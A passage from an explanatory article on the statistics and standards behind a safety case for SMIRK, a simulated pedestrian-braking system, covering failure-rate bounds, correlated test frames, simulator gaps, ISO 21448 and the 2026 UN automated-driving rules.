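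The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 scenarios, and SMIRK braked in all four, as it did in the four altered versions. Even if these eight successes are independent, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 percent, so they do not outweigh the evidence from the images.

### How much a run without failures supports

The formula for planning repeated simulator runs can also be solved for the failure rate p. If a network passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on p is

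p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 30,000 independent scenes without a failure, testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the network fails in at most 0.01 percent of such scenes.

If the 30,000 images are 100 nearly identical frames from each of 300 scenes, the testers have in effect run 300 tests. The bound is then 3/300, or 1 percent, which is a hundred times weaker than the bound for 30,000 independent images.

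For sequences between these extremes, a standard approximation from survey statistics gives the effective number of tests as

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) · r],

where m is the number of frames per scene and r is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same scene.

| Correlation within a scene | Effective number of tests | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
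| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound about eleven times weaker. Recording more frames per scene hardly helps, because as m grows, the effective number of tests approaches the number of scenes divided by r.

SMIRK's misses are correlated. Within 80 meters, the complete component missed about 2 percent of pedestrians. If these misses had been independent, about 0.4 percent of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more, but 2.3 percent did, about six times as many.

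The 208,884 verification images come from only 1,888 scenarios, 1,848 of them with pedestrians. If the component had detected the pedestrian in every image, dividing 3 by the number of images would have suggested a miss rate below 0.0015 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios with pedestrians raises that limit to 0.16 percent. Even the higher limit assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the car will encounter, but the team spaced them evenly over a grid.

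The right unit to count also depends on the claim. The scenario is a reasonable unit for a claim about new walking speeds or directions, but the unit is the figure for a claim about people whose appearance is new to the network, and there were three figures. Three successes out of three would leave an upper bound of 63 percent on the failure rate, and SMIRK did not succeed with all three because of the construction worker.

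No realistic number of tests can establish a very low failure rate on its own, so a safety case for a perception network needs several kinds of evidence. SMIRK's includes measured error rates, tests of particular slices, checks on how the team chose and labeled the data, and tests of the anomaly detector that serves as a safeguard in operation. These can support one another, but they can also conflict, and in SMIRK's case the slice results contradict the claim that the average error rate supports.

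### What the simulated road leaves out

Borg and colleagues stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case doesn't cover night, rain, traffic, groups of people, or a person sitting or lying on the road. It also can't establish fairness beyond sex and age, the only characteristics the team could examine with the simulator's pedestrian figures.

The evidence about ghost braking is especially narrow. Pro-SiVIC shows only what someone has scripted, whereas a camera on a real road also records bins, deer, signs and shadows that nobody planned to test. Apart from the pedestrian or shape, hardly anything in the simulation varies except the clouds, so the claim that SMIRK rejects harmless objects rests on a few geometric solids. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature, and every shape had a single simple one, so the tests don't show how well the radar would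 detect different people.

Borg and colleagues did not compare Pro-SiVIC's images with photographs from a real camera, and an earlier study had found that failures in one simulator may not occur in another. The team recommends moving SMIRK to other simulators and comparing the results with controlled real-world tests.

### What reproducible evidence allows

Publishing results lets other people check them. Because the counts for each slice were available, readers could find SMIRK's weakness with the construction worker without running the system. Someone with the images could also find out in which scenarios the misses occurred, or score the same detections at a stricter IoU threshold.

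Engineers can also verify a repair. If the team retrained the anomaly detector with pictures of the construction worker, they would first run it on the same images to see whether misses of him fall from 2,600 toward the 54 that the pedestrian detector makes alone. They would then rerun the shapes, because an anomaly detector that accepts more people may also accept more pyramids. Finally, as with the school bus correction, they would need to test new cases, here a worker whom neither network had seen.

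Each result applies to only one version of the software. A version of SMIRK is defined by the weights of both networks and several settings, including the confidence of 0.448 at which the pedestrian detector reports a person and the error threshold of 0.004 above which the anomaly detector rejects the detection. The team set the confidence threshold to keep false detections at 0.1 percent on its validation images, but the rate was 0.42 percent in the next set of figures. Changing either threshold moves errors from one hazard to the other without retraining. A safety case for "SMIRK" with no version specified would therefore be ambiguous. A robotaxi fleet that receives frequent updates has the same problem on a larger scale.

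### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a perception network can miss a pedestrian when nothing has broken. ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, covers hazards that arise because a system is not good enough for the situations it is used in. The SMIRK team used the standard while it was still a draft.

Abrecht and colleagues describe the standard's model of cause and effect, in which a triggering condition in the scene activates a weakness in a component, the component produces a wrong output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. With SMIRK, the triggering condition would be the worker's appearance. The weakness is that the anomaly detector was trained on too few kinds of people, the wrong output is the rejected detection, and the dangerous behavior would be a failure to brake. An engineer who recorded only the wrong output might raise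 the rejection threshold, which would help the worker but weaken the protection against ghost braking.

ISO 21448 requires developers to test the dangerous scenarios they know of and to look for ones they don't. They must also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, using numerical criteria they set themselves.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abrecht and colleagues, writing shortly before its release, name it among the standards influenced by the idea of "safety concerns", the underlying reasons a network may have a weakness. They divide these into the openness of the real world, the data, the characteristics of the network, and how developers evaluate it. SMIRK's small ODD removes most of the concerns about the open world. The three training figures are a data concern, and an average that hides the result for the construction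 worker is an evaluation concern. The division is useful because these concerns need different remedies. New pictures would help with the training figures, but only a different pass rule would reveal the result for the construction worker.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The rules do not cover driver assistance such as SMIRK, but they require the same kind of argument from manufacturers. Under the draft, described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a manufacturer must submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.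 Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, record safety data in each vehicle and monitor the system's performance after sale, according to the same article.

Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. For a simulator, good evidence would be a comparison with real objects, like the one in the 3DB experiment. Realistic-looking images are not enough, because only a sensor specialist would notice some simulator errors, such as SMIRK's identical radar signatures.

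The rules leave much to judgment. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". This allows an authority to ask about a construction worker whom no standard test includes. But two authorities could also read the same evidence differently, a problem American courts tried to prevent by demanding objective tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), which is meant to reduce such differences, lists among its subjects safety cases, confirmatory tests by authorities and the credibility of simulation.

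The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China take part only in the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. WAM expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that drafted them, gave January 2027 as the date, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

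The forum's members are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace some physical ones in other vehicle regulations. According to a progress report on GlobalAutoRegs, they have not yet agreed on the levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainty, or the safety margins. SMIRK's results suggest that the margins should depend on the slice, because a simulator may be accurate for a person in a suit but not for one in reflective clothing.

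### Conditions nobody thought of

Varied test data can reveal unexpected weaknesses, though only among the things it contains. SMIRK's engineers had included the construction worker, but apparently not because they expected the anomaly detector to reject him. However, every slice was named before the tests began, and the simulator could produce only what its scripts included.

No description of an ODD is complete, so Abrecht and colleagues recommend recording in many real situations to capture details that nobody specified. Rare conditions will still be missing from the data. If a condition occurs once in a million kilometers, a development fleet that drives 100,000 kilometers has about a 10 percent chance of encountering it. Once 3,000 cars are in service, each driving 1,000 kilometers a week, they will encounter it about three times a week.

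This is the reason to monitor cars in use, which both ISO 21448 and the UN rules require. Conditions also change after testing ends. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooter riders, who are missing from many older datasets. A network would generally mistake them for pedestrians, so it might detect them but predict that they will move at walking pace.

Monitoring helps future tests only if the car records the right events. With a system like SMIRK, an attentive driver may brake for every pedestrian the network misses, so the misses never appear in accident statistics. To capture them, the car could save its images whenever the driver brakes hard while the radar detects an object on a collision course and the network detects no pedestrian. Engineers could look for a property these cases share, collect new examples that share it, and add them to the tests for every later version.

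Developers can also estimate how much they have overlooked before cars go on sale. The SMIRK team used a method from ecology, capture–recapture, to judge how much work remained after several reviewers had inspected its specifications separately. The same method could apply to triggering conditions. If one team finds 20, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

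The teams have found 25 different conditions between them, so about five remain to be found. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every condition is equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to find the obvious conditions and overlook the obscure ones, just as separately trained networks tend to miss the same pedestrians. More than five conditions therefore probably remain.
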